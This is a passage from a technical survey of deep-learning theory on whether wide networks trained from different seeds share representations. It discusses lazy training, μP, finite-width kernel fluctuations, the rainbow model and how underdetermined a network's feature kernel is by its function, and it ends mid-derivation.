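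Lazy training hurts the performance of convolutional networks. Chizat and colleagues widened VGG-11 by a factor of 8 and ResNet-18 by a factor of 7, and trained each on CIFAR-10 both normally and with its output multiplied by ten million. In the rescaled networks, the ReLU units were active for the same inputs after training as before, which strongly suggests that the networks had become linear in their weights.

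| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |

The lazy networks didn't fit their training data, so some of the gap reflects slow optimization rather than the lack of learned features. Chizat and colleagues cite another linearized convolutional network, with a purpose-built architecture, that reached 77.4 percent accuracy without data augmentation. The table also shows that making ordinary networks seven or eight times wider did not make them behave like lazy ones.

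### Can Gaussian processes explain the 2018 result?

Morcos and colleagues reported that wider networks learn more similar representations and remarked that this fits the Gaussian-process limit. They wrote that if each unit is a draw from a Gaussian process, the CCA distance between two layers will go to zero as the number of units increases. This is true of whole untrained layers, since enough draws from the same process will eventually span the same directions. It applies to trained layers only if training barely changes the units, so it can't by itself show that wide networks learn the same features.

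The remark also doesn't fit their experiment, which compared 128 filters from each network at every width. In the Gaussian-process limit, 128 filters from a layer of 3,584 are 128 independent draws, no more alike than 128 draws from a narrower layer. The theory therefore predicts an almost flat curve for untrained networks, perhaps with a slight fall at small widths, where the kernels of the lower layers still vary from seed to seed. Morcos and colleagues measured a curve close to this before training.

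The widest networks were probably not lazy, because training reduced the distance between them from about 0.63 to about 0.28. If they had been lazy, each sampled filter would have responded almost exactly as it did at initialization, so the distance would hardly have changed. CCA can exaggerate small changes along directions with little variance, but PWCCA gives such directions little weight.

### What happens at a fixed learning rate?

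Ordinary networks don't necessarily become lazy as they widen, because the lazy limit also depends on how the learning rate changes with width. The formulas above put the factor 1/√N in front of each sum. Most software leaves this factor out and draws smaller initial weights instead. The initial network computes the same kind of function either way, but the same learning rate changes that function by different amounts. According to Lee and colleagues, a rate in the version with the factor is larger than the equivalent conventional rate by a factor of the width. Jacot and colleagues compare their rate of 1.0 to a rate of 0.01 in a conventional network of width 100.

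If we keep the conventional learning rate at 0.01 and widen the network to 10,000 units, the equivalent rate in the other version rises to 100. The linear approximation holds only below a threshold rate, so a wide enough network leaves the range in which Lee and colleagues proved it applies. To approach the lazy limit with gradient descent, we would have to lower the conventional rate roughly in proportion to 1/N.

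Training with Adam is even further from lazy training, because each step can change a unit's total input more in a wider network. With N inputs and a learning rate of η, one step can change that total by up to about ηN. The change would vanish with width only if the learning rate fell faster than 1/N.

At the learning rate of 0.001 that Morcos and colleagues used, this effect could be large. A filter in the last convolutional layer takes 9 × 128 = 1,152 inputs in their narrowest networks and 9 × 3,584 = 32,256 in their widest. If the weight changes all push the filter's total input in the same direction, a single step could shift that input by about the size of a typical activation in the narrowest networks and by about 32 times that size in the widest. Batch normalization would rescale the response to a normal size, but it couldn't restore the filter's initial pattern of responses. By this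 estimate, the widest networks were the least likely to be lazy.

An experiment by Vyas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used Adam to train conventionally parameterized transformers on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same learning rate at every width. This rate was too large for the widest models, whose loss stayed flat because their weights changed too much rather than too little. This is only one experiment, and a flat loss is not evidence of how similar wide models would be if they trained successfully.

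In the same paper, Vyas and colleagues also found that networks became lazier as they widened under the other convention, which keeps the factor 1/√N in front of each sum. They trained four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, choosing the settings so that networks of width 128 would behave identically under this scaling and under one designed to preserve feature learning. With the 1/√N scaling, wider networks trained more slowly, and their NTKs aligned less well with the correct labels. However, the networks would have needed to be much wider for the lazy limit to describe them consistently.

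### Separating inherited agreement from learned agreement

Comparisons with untrained networks can show whether wide networks are lazy. For very wide networks, we would expect the following:

| CKA between | Lazy networks | Networks that learn features |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained networks | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Two trained networks | Near 1 | Near 1 if they learn the same features |
| A trained network and its own initial state | Near 1 | Clearly below 1 |
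| A trained network and a different untrained network | Near 1 | Clearly below 1 |

The low similarity that Kornblith and colleagues found between trained and untrained networks belongs in the last row. Their trained networks had 96 to 192 channels and were clearly not lazy. The early layers of different trained networks were similar even when one network had trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Kornblith and colleagues also compared untrained networks with one another, but they published only heat maps of the results, for a single design at one width, so it is hard to say how much of the rise in CKA with width was already there at initialization.

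The width experiment by Kornblith and colleagues provides some indirect evidence that inherited kernels can't explain the agreement at every width. Inherited kernels disagree mainly because of random variation between seeds. Vyas and colleagues cite theoretical results that the average NTK at width N differs from its infinite-width limit by order 1/N, while individual networks vary around that average by the much larger order 1/√N. If the feature kernel behaves the same way, a narrow network should be more similar to a very wide one than to another narrow one, but Kornblith and colleagues generally found the opposite.

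The average kernel would also change with width if the narrow networks learned features while the widest ones had become lazy, but accuracy makes this unlikely. A wider network in the same family of architectures was more accurate, at about 94 percent, whereas the lazy networks that Chizat and colleagues trained reached only about 60 percent. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different architectures and training settings.

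Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the NTK itself during training. They measured the distance between the kernels at two times as

$$S(t,t') = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_t \Theta_{t'}^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_t\Theta_t^\top)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{t'}\Theta_{t'}^\top)}},$$

which is one minus an uncentered version of CKA, applied to the NTK instead of the feature kernel. In ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kernel changed rapidly during the first few epochs and then continued to change at a steady speed. A lazy network's kernel would have stayed almost constant.

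Fort and colleagues tested whether the changes were useful by training each network normally up to a chosen point, replacing it with its linear approximation there, and continuing training. Replacing it at the very start gave lazy training with the initial kernel. Within three to four epochs, the NTK outperformed the initial one by a factor of three. When they replaced the network after 15 to 45 percent of the training time, the linear approximation performed as well as a network trained normally to the end.

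Fort and colleagues also trained copies of a partly trained network on the same data in different orders. Copies made after the first two or three epochs ended in the same region of low loss, with no barrier on the straight line between their weights. Copies made earlier ended in different regions, so the initial weights alone don't determine where training ends. However, two networks in different regions can still have the same feature kernel, for example if they differ only in the order of their units.

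The NTK also depends on the outgoing weights, so a change in it is not quite the same as a change in representation. The main experiments used a single architecture, ResNet-20, so they don't show whether the kernel changes less in wider networks. A more direct test would repeat the 2018 and 2019 width experiments, save each network's initial weights, and compute the CKA between every trained layer and the same layer at initialization. If the networks were becoming lazy as they widened, this similarity would rise towards 1.

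## Can wide networks learn features and still agree?

The networks in the 2018 and 2019 width experiments were probably not lazy, so kernels set at initialization can't explain most of their agreement. In another infinite-width limit, hidden units keep learning however wide the layer is. Networks that start from different random weights still reach the same feature kernel in this limit, because training applies the same rule to every unit.

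### A smaller output and a larger learning rate

Take the one-hidden-layer network from the previous section, but divide the sum by N instead of √N:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x).$$

The output is now less sensitive to each unit by a factor of √N. To keep the output learning at the same speed, we raise the learning rate from η to ηN. One step of gradient descent on a single example with target y then changes the weights of unit j by

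$$\Delta w_j = -\eta N\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\frac{1}{N}\,a_j\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x)\,x = -\eta\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,a_j\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x)\,x .$$

The factors of N cancel, so each unit moves by an amount that doesn't depend on width. The first-order change in the output has the same formula as in the lazy network, so both networks fit the example at about the same speed. But each unit in this network moves √N times as far. At a width of 10,000, a unit that would change by about 1 percent in the lazy network changes by about 100 percent in this one.

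The feature kernel moves too. Suppose that the units are linear, x has length 1, the target is 1, and only the hidden weights train. Write h for a unit's response to x. The output starts near zero, so one step changes each h to about h + ηa, and the kernel entry for x with itself becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (h_j + \eta a_j)^2 \approx 1 + 2\eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_j a_j h_j + \eta^2 .$$

The middle term vanishes as N grows, because a and h start out unrelated. The last term is an average of squares, so its terms can't cancel. With η = 0.5, the entry rises from 1 to 1.25 for any large width and any seed. With 1/√N in front of the output, the same step would change the entry by an amount of order 1/N.

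### Why every seed reaches the same kernel

In the update above, the change in a unit depends on its own weights, the training example and the output f. The other units affect this change only through f, which is an average over all units. This choice of scales is called the mean-field parameterization because physicists call such an average a mean field.

At initialization, f is an average of N terms with random signs, so it has a typical size of 1/√N and tends to zero for every seed. In the limit, every unit in every network therefore receives the same error signal at the first step. The units begin as independent draws from one distribution, and the step applies the same function to each of them, so they remain independent draws from one distribution, though no longer the initial one. Their average again gives the same f for every seed, and the argument repeats at the next step. After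 t steps, the kernel is

$$K_t(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{(a,w)\sim\pi_t}\big[\sigma(w^\top x)\,\sigma(w^\top x')\big],$$

where π is the distribution of a unit's weights after t steps. The kernel is the same for every seed because of the law of large numbers, just as it was before training, but now it depends on the data and the labels.

The outputs agree as well. Infinitely wide lazy networks disagree on new inputs because each trained function still depends on its random initial function. Here the initial function is zero in the limit, so it causes no disagreement.

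This argument applies only to randomness in the initial weights. Width alone does not remove the effect of training order, because two networks trained on the same examples in different orders still receive different error signals at each step. Small learning rates should reduce this effect.

### Deeper networks

Putting 1/N in front of every layer doesn't work in a deep network. A hidden unit in the second layer adds N terms with random signs. Their sum has a typical size of √N, so dividing by N sends the unit's input to zero as width grows. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) confirms that this happens at initialization to all units beyond the first layer, but also shows that such networks can still start learning features from the first gradient step.

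*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) looks for a scaling that lets every layer learn from an ordinary random start. It considers every rule that multiplies a layer's weights, the initial size of those weights and the learning rate by powers of the width. Its maximal update parameterization, or μP, changes each layer as much as possible while keeping the activations and outputs bounded. With one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field parameterization.

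If we absorb the multipliers into the weights themselves, the difference from the lazy scaling comes down to a few factors of N:

| | Initial size of output weights | Learning rate, first layer | Learning rate, hidden layers | Learning rate, output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent-kernel scaling (lazy limit) | 1/√N | 1 | 1/N | 1/N |
| Maximal update parameterization | 1/N | N | 1 | 1/N |

The initial weights below the output have the same size in both rows. The rates are for plain gradient descent. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the theory to other architectures and to adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

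Yang and Hu proved that any such rule has one of two kinds of limit, provided that it is stable and the output changes during training. If the last hidden layer's activations change by an amount of order N^(−r), then either r = 0 and the network learns features, or r > 0 and the network follows a fixed kernel. The theorem requires a nonlinearity, because the linear example above, with its output weights frozen, learns features and also follows a fixed kernel. They also proved that whenever the last layer learns features in the limit, its feature kernel changes, so the activations can't merely rotate and leave the kernel as it was.

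According to the theorem, the conventional parameterization has no stable feature-learning limit. Its learning rate must fall as 1/N to keep the outputs from growing without bound, and at that rate the network becomes lazy. In a CIFAR-10 test of networks with two hidden layers, the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/N under the conventional parameterization and stayed constant under μP.

As before, the limit for deep networks relies on the activations of a wide layer behaving roughly like independent draws from one distribution at any fixed training step. Yang and Hu's method computes that distribution layer by layer and step by step. On a word-embedding task, they computed the infinite-width network exactly and found that finite networks approached its accuracy as they widened. The embeddings of American cities and states separated into two groups in the feature-learning limit, while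 those in the lazy limit were essentially random. The theorems hold for a fixed number of training steps as N goes to infinity, so they don't establish how wide a network must be to stay near the limit for a given length of training.

### How wide is wide enough?

Vyas and colleagues measured this in 2023 in networks of ordinary size. They trained the networks with μP and, in most experiments, online, so that each network saw each example only once. They judged consistency by comparing each width with the next and with the widest.

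The loss curves became nearly identical at widths that people actually use:

| Task | Length of training | Width for near-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million small images | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, heavily augmented | four passes | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103, predicting hidden words | one pass | about 4,000 |

The networks agreed on individual inputs as well as on average. Throughout training, the output for the correct answer on a given test image or hidden word approached a stable value as width increased.

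Representations followed the same pattern. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-5m, the CKA between each network and the widest one rose towards 1 as width increased. In transformers, the feedforward layers' kernels and the attention matrices (which record how much each position in the text draws on the others) also approached those of the widest model.

As in the 2019 experiment, growing similarity to the widest network is only weak evidence of a limit. Vyas and colleagues have better evidence for a limit in the training losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, which follow

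$$\text{Loss} = C N^{-\beta} + D$$

almost perfectly. Differences between successive widths could shrink while the loss kept drifting for ever, as the partial sums of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … do, but a good fit with β well above zero makes this unlikely.

The kernels they converged to were learned. In another run, on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, the last layer's kernel showed very little structure at initialization. After training it had a clear structure that was similar at every width. The distribution of inputs to the units changed too. Before training it was Gaussian, as the theory of random networks predicts. After training, in the final block of the ResNets, it was clearly not Gaussian, yet had almost the same shape at each width. A lazy network would have kept its initial Gaussian shape. (In the transformers the distribution stayed close to Gaussian, though with a different mean and spread.)

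This is the best evidence so far that wide networks can share something they have learned, but it shows agreement across widths more strongly than agreement across seeds. Vyas and colleagues pooled the units of eight networks to draw the ResNet histograms and averaged some of the kernels over seeds, which hides the differences between seeds. Their networks also saw the data in the same order, so only the initial weights varied. The evidence about single networks comes mainly from their outputs, whose variance across initializations fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the width.

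### Why tangent-kernel scaling is less consistent

Tangent-kernel scaling also gives every seed the same kernel in the infinite-width limit. Vyas and colleagues nevertheless found that networks with this scaling were not consistent at realistic widths, because the amount of feature learning changes with width.

Under both scalings, a network of finite width N differs from its infinite-width limit because it has a limited sample of units. Under tangent-kernel scaling, it also differs because its hidden units move at a speed proportional to 1/√N. Increasing the width from 128 to 2,048 cuts that speed to a quarter, so the wider network learns by a noticeably different process. The network approaches its limit only once the speed is close to zero. Under μP, the speed doesn't depend on width, so only the sampling error remains.

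Under tangent-kernel scaling, networks of the same width can still agree across seeds because they all learn features at the same reduced speed, but networks of different widths do not agree. This may be relevant to Kornblith and colleagues' finding that networks resembled others of their own width more than they resembled the widest networks. If they used the conventional parameterization, as most people did in 2019, the effective training procedure changed with width, and the average kernel would have changed too.

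### Where the consistency breaks down

Networks of different widths drift apart as training continues. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, all widths agreed at first, then the narrow networks fell behind one after another, while wider ones stayed together for longer. A simplified model makes this easy to see. Suppose that the error along one direction shrinks at a rate λ in an infinitely wide network and at the slightly slower rate λ − k/N at width N. After time t, the ratio of the two errors is

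$$\frac{e^{-(\lambda - k/N)t}}{e^{-\lambda t}} = e^{kt/N}.$$

A small difference in rate therefore grows into a large difference in error, and keeping the ratio fixed requires widening the network in proportion to training time. Vyas and colleagues stress that they held training time fixed. Developers usually train larger models for longer, and it is an open question whether wide models still agree in that case.

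Networks of different widths agree less when training repeats the data. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many epochs on 200,000 images, the training loss did not converge to a common value even at their largest widths, though test performance did. These training losses were close to zero, so they compared them on a logarithmic scale, which magnifies small differences. With 50,000 images and random labels on half of them, even test performance differed a lot between widths, and averaging the outputs of some groups of narrow networks gave better results than doing the same with wider ones. For a ConvNeXt on ImageNet, the loss curves for different widths separated after about five epochs.

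Most of the seed experiments in earlier sections trained on the same data many times. The 20-epoch run on CIFAR-10 suggests that kernels can stay consistent for a while when data is repeated, but the 2018 experiment trained for much longer than that.

Theory predicts an exponent of β = 1 for every task if the network is close to its infinite-width limit, but the measured exponents depended on the task and differed significantly from 1. Networks late in training therefore can't be just small perturbations of the infinitely wide network, even where they seem to be approaching it.

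### What finite width does to the kernel

The prediction β = 1 comes from work such as that of Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, who calculated how far a finite network strays from the feature-learning limit. To leading order, the kernel at width N with seed s is

$$K_N^{(s)} = K_\infty + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,\xi^{(s)} + \frac{1}{N}\,B + \dots,$$

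where ξ is random noise with mean zero that differs between seeds, and B is a shift common to all of them. Two seeds therefore differ by order 1/√N, and the gap between their CKA and 1 shrinks as 1/N. Untrained and lazy networks have the same rate. A curve of CKA against width can't distinguish learned agreement from inherited agreement by its shape, and the comparison with initialization remains necessary.

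Learning can remove some of the randomness that a network starts with. Bordelon and Pehlevan control laziness through the output scale, as Chizat and colleagues did, but they divide the output by a factor γ, so a larger γ means more feature learning. In 1,000 small networks with one hidden layer of 256 units, each trained on a single example, the variance of the tangent kernel across seeds first rose during training and then fell to a lower value. Networks that learned features more strongly also varied less in their predictions for a new input.

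Depth makes agreement harder. In a four-layer linear network, noise accumulated from layer to layer, and stronger feature learning increased the difference in noise between layers. Relative to the size of the kernel, though, the noise still fell with more feature learning. This accumulation is consistent with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that later layers needed more channels before they agreed, and it does not depend on first-layer filters being simple.

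More training data can also increase the noise. In a two-layer linear network trained on P mutually orthogonal inputs, the variance in the training predictions grows as P/N, and the calculation breaks down once P is comparable to N. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far more than any layer in these experiments has channels. Photographs are strongly correlated, so the effective P must be smaller, but a large P relative to N may be one reason the leading terms describe small problems better than large ones.

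Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the theory on six-layer convolutional networks, training eight seeds at each width on CIFAR-10. Wider networks had more variance across seeds at the same point in training, because they were learning faster, but consistently had less at equal training accuracy. The 2018 experiment could not separate width from accuracy. Comparing networks at equal accuracy comes close to providing the missing control, although Bordelon and Pehlevan measured outputs instead of hidden layers. Raising γ at a fixed width of 64 also reduced the variance and barely changed accuracy.

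The common shift B was large. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes the noise, but Vyas and colleagues found that the average still gave worse results than a single wide network. They traced the difference to the tangent kernel. Its eigenvalues were nearly the same at every width, but in narrow networks more of the task lay along eigenvectors that the network learns slowly. Narrow networks therefore have a shared bias as well as more noise. The networks in the 2019 experiment were probably too narrow for the noise to outweigh this bias, unless their parameterization caused the difference between widths.

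Bordelon and Pehlevan describe the calculation as rigorous by the standards of physics, but a mathematical proof would need further assumptions.

### The rainbow model

The mean-field argument follows training step by step, which is very hard to do for a real deep network. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) instead ask what the trained weights would have to look like for wide networks to agree at every layer.

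In one hidden layer, it is enough for each unit's weights to be an independent draw from a common distribution. The second layer is harder, because its weights multiply the activations of the first, and these differ between seeds by a rotation. A weight vector that does something useful in one network would be meaningless in another. The rainbow model assumes that the second layer compensates. If the matrix A rotates the first layer's activations into a fixed frame of reference shared by all seeds, the second layer's weights are

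$$W_2 = W_2' A,$$

where the rows of W₂′ are independent draws from a distribution that is the same for every seed. Later layers follow the same pattern.

Guth and colleagues proved that networks of this kind converge at every layer as they widen. For one hidden layer with activations φ̂ (scaled by 1/√N), kernel k̂ and limits φ and k, the theorem says that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat k(x,x') - k(x,x')\big|^2 \le \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert A\hat\varphi(x) - \varphi(x)\big\rVert^2 \le c\,N^{-\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha-1}{2(2\alpha-1)} .$$

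Here α describes how fast the variance falls across the layer's principal directions, with the k-th direction having variance of at most order k^(−α). The constant c doesn't depend on the number of inputs to the layer. In a deep network, the layers' errors add up, but each still vanishes. The exponent η is at most 1/4, so the bound shrinks slowly as width grows. With α = 2, the layer must be 64 times as wide to halve the bound. Guth and colleagues suspect the true rate is about twice as fast.

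The theorem assumes that the weights have this form. The assumptions hold at initialization, where every row is an independent Gaussian draw, but whether gradient descent preserves them during training is an open problem.

Guth and colleagues therefore tested the conclusion on trained networks, using both ResNet-18 on ImageNet and learned scattering networks. In the latter, the spatial filters are fixed wavelets and training only sets how the channels combine. They varied the width by a factor of 64, fitted a rotation from each network to a wide reference network on the training images, and measured the remaining error on test images. A wider layer allows a more flexible rotation, but this could not lower the test error just by overfitting the training images.

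For scattering networks on CIFAR-10, the error fell with width in all seven layers. For ResNet-18, it fell in most layers, but the decline slowed in the last few, where the error was still about as large as the activations at the greatest width. So the layers that matter most for the labels did not agree up to rotation at these widths. In the scattering networks, α was close to 1, where the guaranteed rate drops to zero, so these networks converged faster than the theorem guarantees. Guth and colleagues used the conventional parameterization and did not adjust the learning rate for width, so some convergence over this range is possible without μP.

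They also examined what the networks had learned. In the scattering networks on CIFAR-10, the trained weights of a layer were approximately

$$W = G\,C^{1/2},$$

where G is a matrix of independent random numbers and C is a covariance matrix that determines which combinations of inputs the units favour. Training changed C and left G close to its initial value. After rotation, the important directions of C were the same across seeds. Guth and colleagues then threw the trained weights away, drew a new G at random, and obtained networks about as accurate as the originals, provided they were wide.

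If this description is right, it explains how networks can agree on what they learn even though their neurons don't match. Networks trained from different seeds learn the same C, but each keeps its own G from initialization, and the individual neurons come from G. The description was less accurate for smaller networks and harder datasets, and the fixed wavelets in this architecture probably make it more accurate.

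### Why kernels converge before neurons do

Both accounts treat the units of a layer as a random sample. The feature kernel is an average over these units, and two large samples from the same distribution have nearly the same averages, so two wide networks have nearly the same kernel. Matching individual neurons requires much more, because each unit in one network must have a close counterpart in the other.

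Statisticians measure this with the Wasserstein distance. For two samples of N points, it is the average distance between partners under the best one-to-one pairing. A counting argument in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) shows why the distance shrinks slowly. Let each unit be a point in d dimensions, and put a ball of radius ε around each of the N units in one network. The balls cover a volume of at most about Nε^d. Unless ε is at least of order N^(−1/d), they miss a fixed share of the distribution, and units of the other network that fall in the gaps have no partner within ε. The typical distance between partners is therefore at least of order

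$$N^{-1/d}.$$

Weed and Bach (2017) show in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that this is the exact rate for a d-dimensional distribution when d is above 2. The error of an ordinary average, by contrast, shrinks as 1/√N in any number of dimensions, even infinitely many (*Statistical optimal transport*, 2024).

| | Error left after widening 32× | Error left after widening 1,000× | Widening needed to halve the error |
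|---|---|---|---|
| Matched units, d = 3 | 31% | 10% | 8× |
| Matched units, d = 10 | 71% | 50% | about 1,000× |
| Matched units, d = 30 | 89% | 79% | about a billion× |
| Kernel, any d | 18% | 3% | 4× |

With ten dimensions, making a layer a thousand times as wide only halves the distance between matched units. Thirty dimensions is a reasonable figure, since a first-layer filter in the 2019 experiment had 27 weights, and Guth and colleagues found that about 30 directions of the weights accounted for most of the accuracy in a small scattering network with 128 channels.

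This agrees with the nearly flat curve that Brown and colleagues measured for ResNet-20 only if d is large. For responses scaled to unit length, the squared distance between two units is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. If matched units began with a correlation of 0.5, making the network 32 times wider would raise it to about 0.60 with d = 30, which would be visible on a graph, but only to 0.53 with d = 100. In hidden layers d may well be this large or larger, because each filter takes input from every channel below it and so gains weights as the network widens. The distance might then not shrink at all.

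The kernel avoids the problem because it sums over units instead of matching them one by one across networks. If one network has slightly too many units in one region and too few in a neighbouring one, the excess and the shortage nearly cancel in the sum. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples in $W^{-{\alpha}, p}$* (2025) proves a general version of this. It compares a sample with the distribution it was drawn from, using distances that are weaker than Wasserstein's and give less weight to fine detail, and shows that these distances shrink as 1/√N. The dimension affects the constant but not the exponent.

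Rotations benefit in the same way because they can mix many units of one network to reproduce one unit of the other. Guth and colleagues contrast their theorem with a bound by Entezari and colleagues, which applies to reordering the units and has a rate that gets worse as the number of inputs grows.

The same reasoning underlies proofs that two networks' weights can be averaged after their units are reordered. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) shows that two sufficiently wide two-layer networks, trained by stochastic gradient descent, are very likely to be linearly connected once their units are in matching order. For deeper networks with independent neuron weights, it gives upper and lower bounds on the required width. The proofs rest on the Wasserstein rate, so this width can grow exponentially with d. Real networks average well at far smaller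 widths, which gives further reason to doubt that matched neurons are responsible. The exception would be networks whose weights vary in only a few directions, and the paper's experiments find that the dimension of the weight distribution is correlated with how well networks connect.

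## Does computing the same function force wide networks to share a representation?

Wide networks trained from different seeds tend to produce similar outputs. Vyas and colleagues, for example, found that the variance of the outputs across initializations fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the width. Similar outputs don't guarantee similar hidden layers, however, because a network can compute exactly the same function with many different feature kernels, and the number of possible kernels grows with width.

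Wide networks can compute the same function with different representations partly because a task usually needs only some of the information in a layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats representational similarity as functional similarity on one very demanding task, reconstructing the input. Similarity on that task guarantees similarity on every task derived from it. The reverse doesn't hold, because two classifiers can give the same labels while discarding different irrelevant details. For example, one might discard the background and the other the object's position.

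### Changing the kernel without changing the output

Even two networks that keep the same information can have different kernels. Take a network whose input is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, so that there are four possible inputs. It has two ReLU units and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(x_1) + \sigma(x_2).$$

Over the four inputs, the two units are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Now replace the first unit with two copies of itself and give each copy half the original outgoing weight. The output is the same for every input, but the kernel counts the first unit twice. The CKA between the old layer and the new one is

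$$\frac{2 + 1}{\sqrt{1+1}\,\sqrt{4+1}} \approx 0.95 .$$

With ten copies, each carrying a tenth of the outgoing weight, it falls to 0.77. CCA stays at 1 because copies add no new directions.

A unit with an outgoing weight of zero can change the kernel much more. Suppose networks A and B each have one unit, with A computing σ(x₁) and B computing σ(x₂). Their CKA is 0. If we add B's unit to A, with its incoming weight tripled and its outgoing weight set to zero, A still computes σ(x₁), but its CKA with B is now 9/√82, or 0.99, and its CKA with the original A is 0.11. CCA doesn't help either. The enlarged layer contains both units, so CCA gives it a perfect score against both B and the original A.

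In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out this freedom exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute W₂W₁x. They derived equations for every pair of weight matrices that minimizes the training error. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but generally changes the kernel, unless Q is a rotation or reflection. The hidden layer can also respond to parts of the input that don't matter for the task, as long as the output weights cancel these responses. To show how little the task constrains the hidden layer, they picked a solution whose hidden representations form the outline of an elephant.

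They also changed a trained ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units so that its activations for 1,024 MNIST images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label stayed the same for every training image. Preserving these labels is a weaker condition than computing the same function, because the network's confidence and its labels for new images could change.

### The range of possible kernels grows with width

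Theiss and colleagues studied nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They collected the known ways of changing such a network's weights without changing its output for any input, and showed that all of them affect the hidden layer by adding, duplicating or rescaling units, or by reversing these operations.

In a ReLU network, each unit bends the function along the boundary where the unit switches on. If the network's function bends at some boundary, at least one unit must produce that bend. Other units can be present without affecting the function, either because their outgoing weights are zero or because their effects cancel. The kernel, before dividing by the width, is therefore

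$$K = \sum_{\ell} \gamma_\ell\, f_\ell f_\ell^\top + \sum_{k} \gamma_k\, u_k u_k^\top ,$$

where each f is the response of a unit that the function needs and each u the response of one that it doesn't. Rescaling can give the coefficients γ any positive values.

Let 𝓡 with subscript N be the set of kernels that a network of width N can have while computing a given function. Then

$$\mathcal{R}_N \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{N+1},$$

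because a unit with all its weights set to zero makes the network wider without changing either the kernel or the output. Theiss and colleagues then chose a fixed reference kernel and asked how similar or dissimilar to it the network could be. They measured similarity by the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of the two kernels, rather than by CKA. The gap between the highest and lowest possible similarity increases with every added unit until it reaches a maximum.

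That maximum is the same for every function. We can make a unit's contribution to the kernel as small as we like by shrinking its incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing weights to compensate, so the units that the function doesn't need can dominate the kernel. The limits therefore depend only on the nonlinearity, the test inputs and the reference kernel.

How wide must the network be to reach them? With P test inputs, a kernel has P(P − 1)/2 distinct off-diagonal entries, and the correlation ignores their mean, which removes one degree of freedom. Each unneeded unit adds one adjustable term to the kernel, and no more terms are necessary than there are degrees of freedom. The range therefore reaches its maximum at a width of no more than

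$$N^\star + \frac{P(P-1)}{2} - 1,$$

where N* is the smallest width to which these operations can reduce the network. For 10 test inputs this means 44 extra units, for 100 it means 4,949, and for 1,000 it means 499,499.

Imitating a particular network can take far fewer units. To approach the kernel of a network with L units and the same nonlinearity, we can add copies of its L units with outgoing weights of zero and then amplify them, as in the example with A and B. A 200-unit network that needs only 100 units for its own function could therefore have nearly the same kernel as any 100-unit network, even if the two compute completely different functions.

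The test inputs can limit this freedom. If they are −1, 0 and 1, a ReLU unit that responds to both −1 and 1 must also respond to 0, so no ReLU network can represent the two outer inputs as similar to each other and unlike the middle one. Theiss and colleagues showed that no ReLU network has a positive correlation with a reference kernel with this pattern. These restrictions disappear when no test input is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to 1. This usually holds when each input contains at least as many numbers as there are test inputs, as with a few hundred photographs. The possible similarities then range from −1 to 1 for any reference kernel.

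Wider networks can compute the same function with a greater range of kernels, so matching outputs alone can't explain why wide networks have similar kernels. The similarity must also depend on the distribution of initial weights, the training process or regularization. In lazy training, it comes from the distribution of initial weights, since two very wide lazy networks have nearly identical kernels even if they were trained on different tasks.

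This also weakens the argument that harder tasks must produce more agreement because they have fewer solutions. Theiss and colleagues point out that developers usually make models larger as tasks become harder, so the number of possible representations need not fall.

These results show which kernels are possible, but not how often training reaches unusual ones. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU units on XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent from random starting weights found six solutions in two families, and the kernels of one family were almost uncorrelated with those of the other. However, the two families compute different functions that agree on the four training inputs, so this example shows that a task can leave both the function and the kernel undetermined.

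### What the output fixes in the last layer

The last hidden layer is a partial exception, because only one linear step separates it from the output. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* analyses models that assign probabilities to labels by

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)},$$

where f(x) is the last layer's activation vector, with M entries, and g(y) holds the output weights for label y. Standard image classifiers have this form, and so do language models that predict the next token.

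Choose a reference label y₀. Subtracting its log probability removes the denominator:

$$\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x) = f(x)^\top \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big).$$

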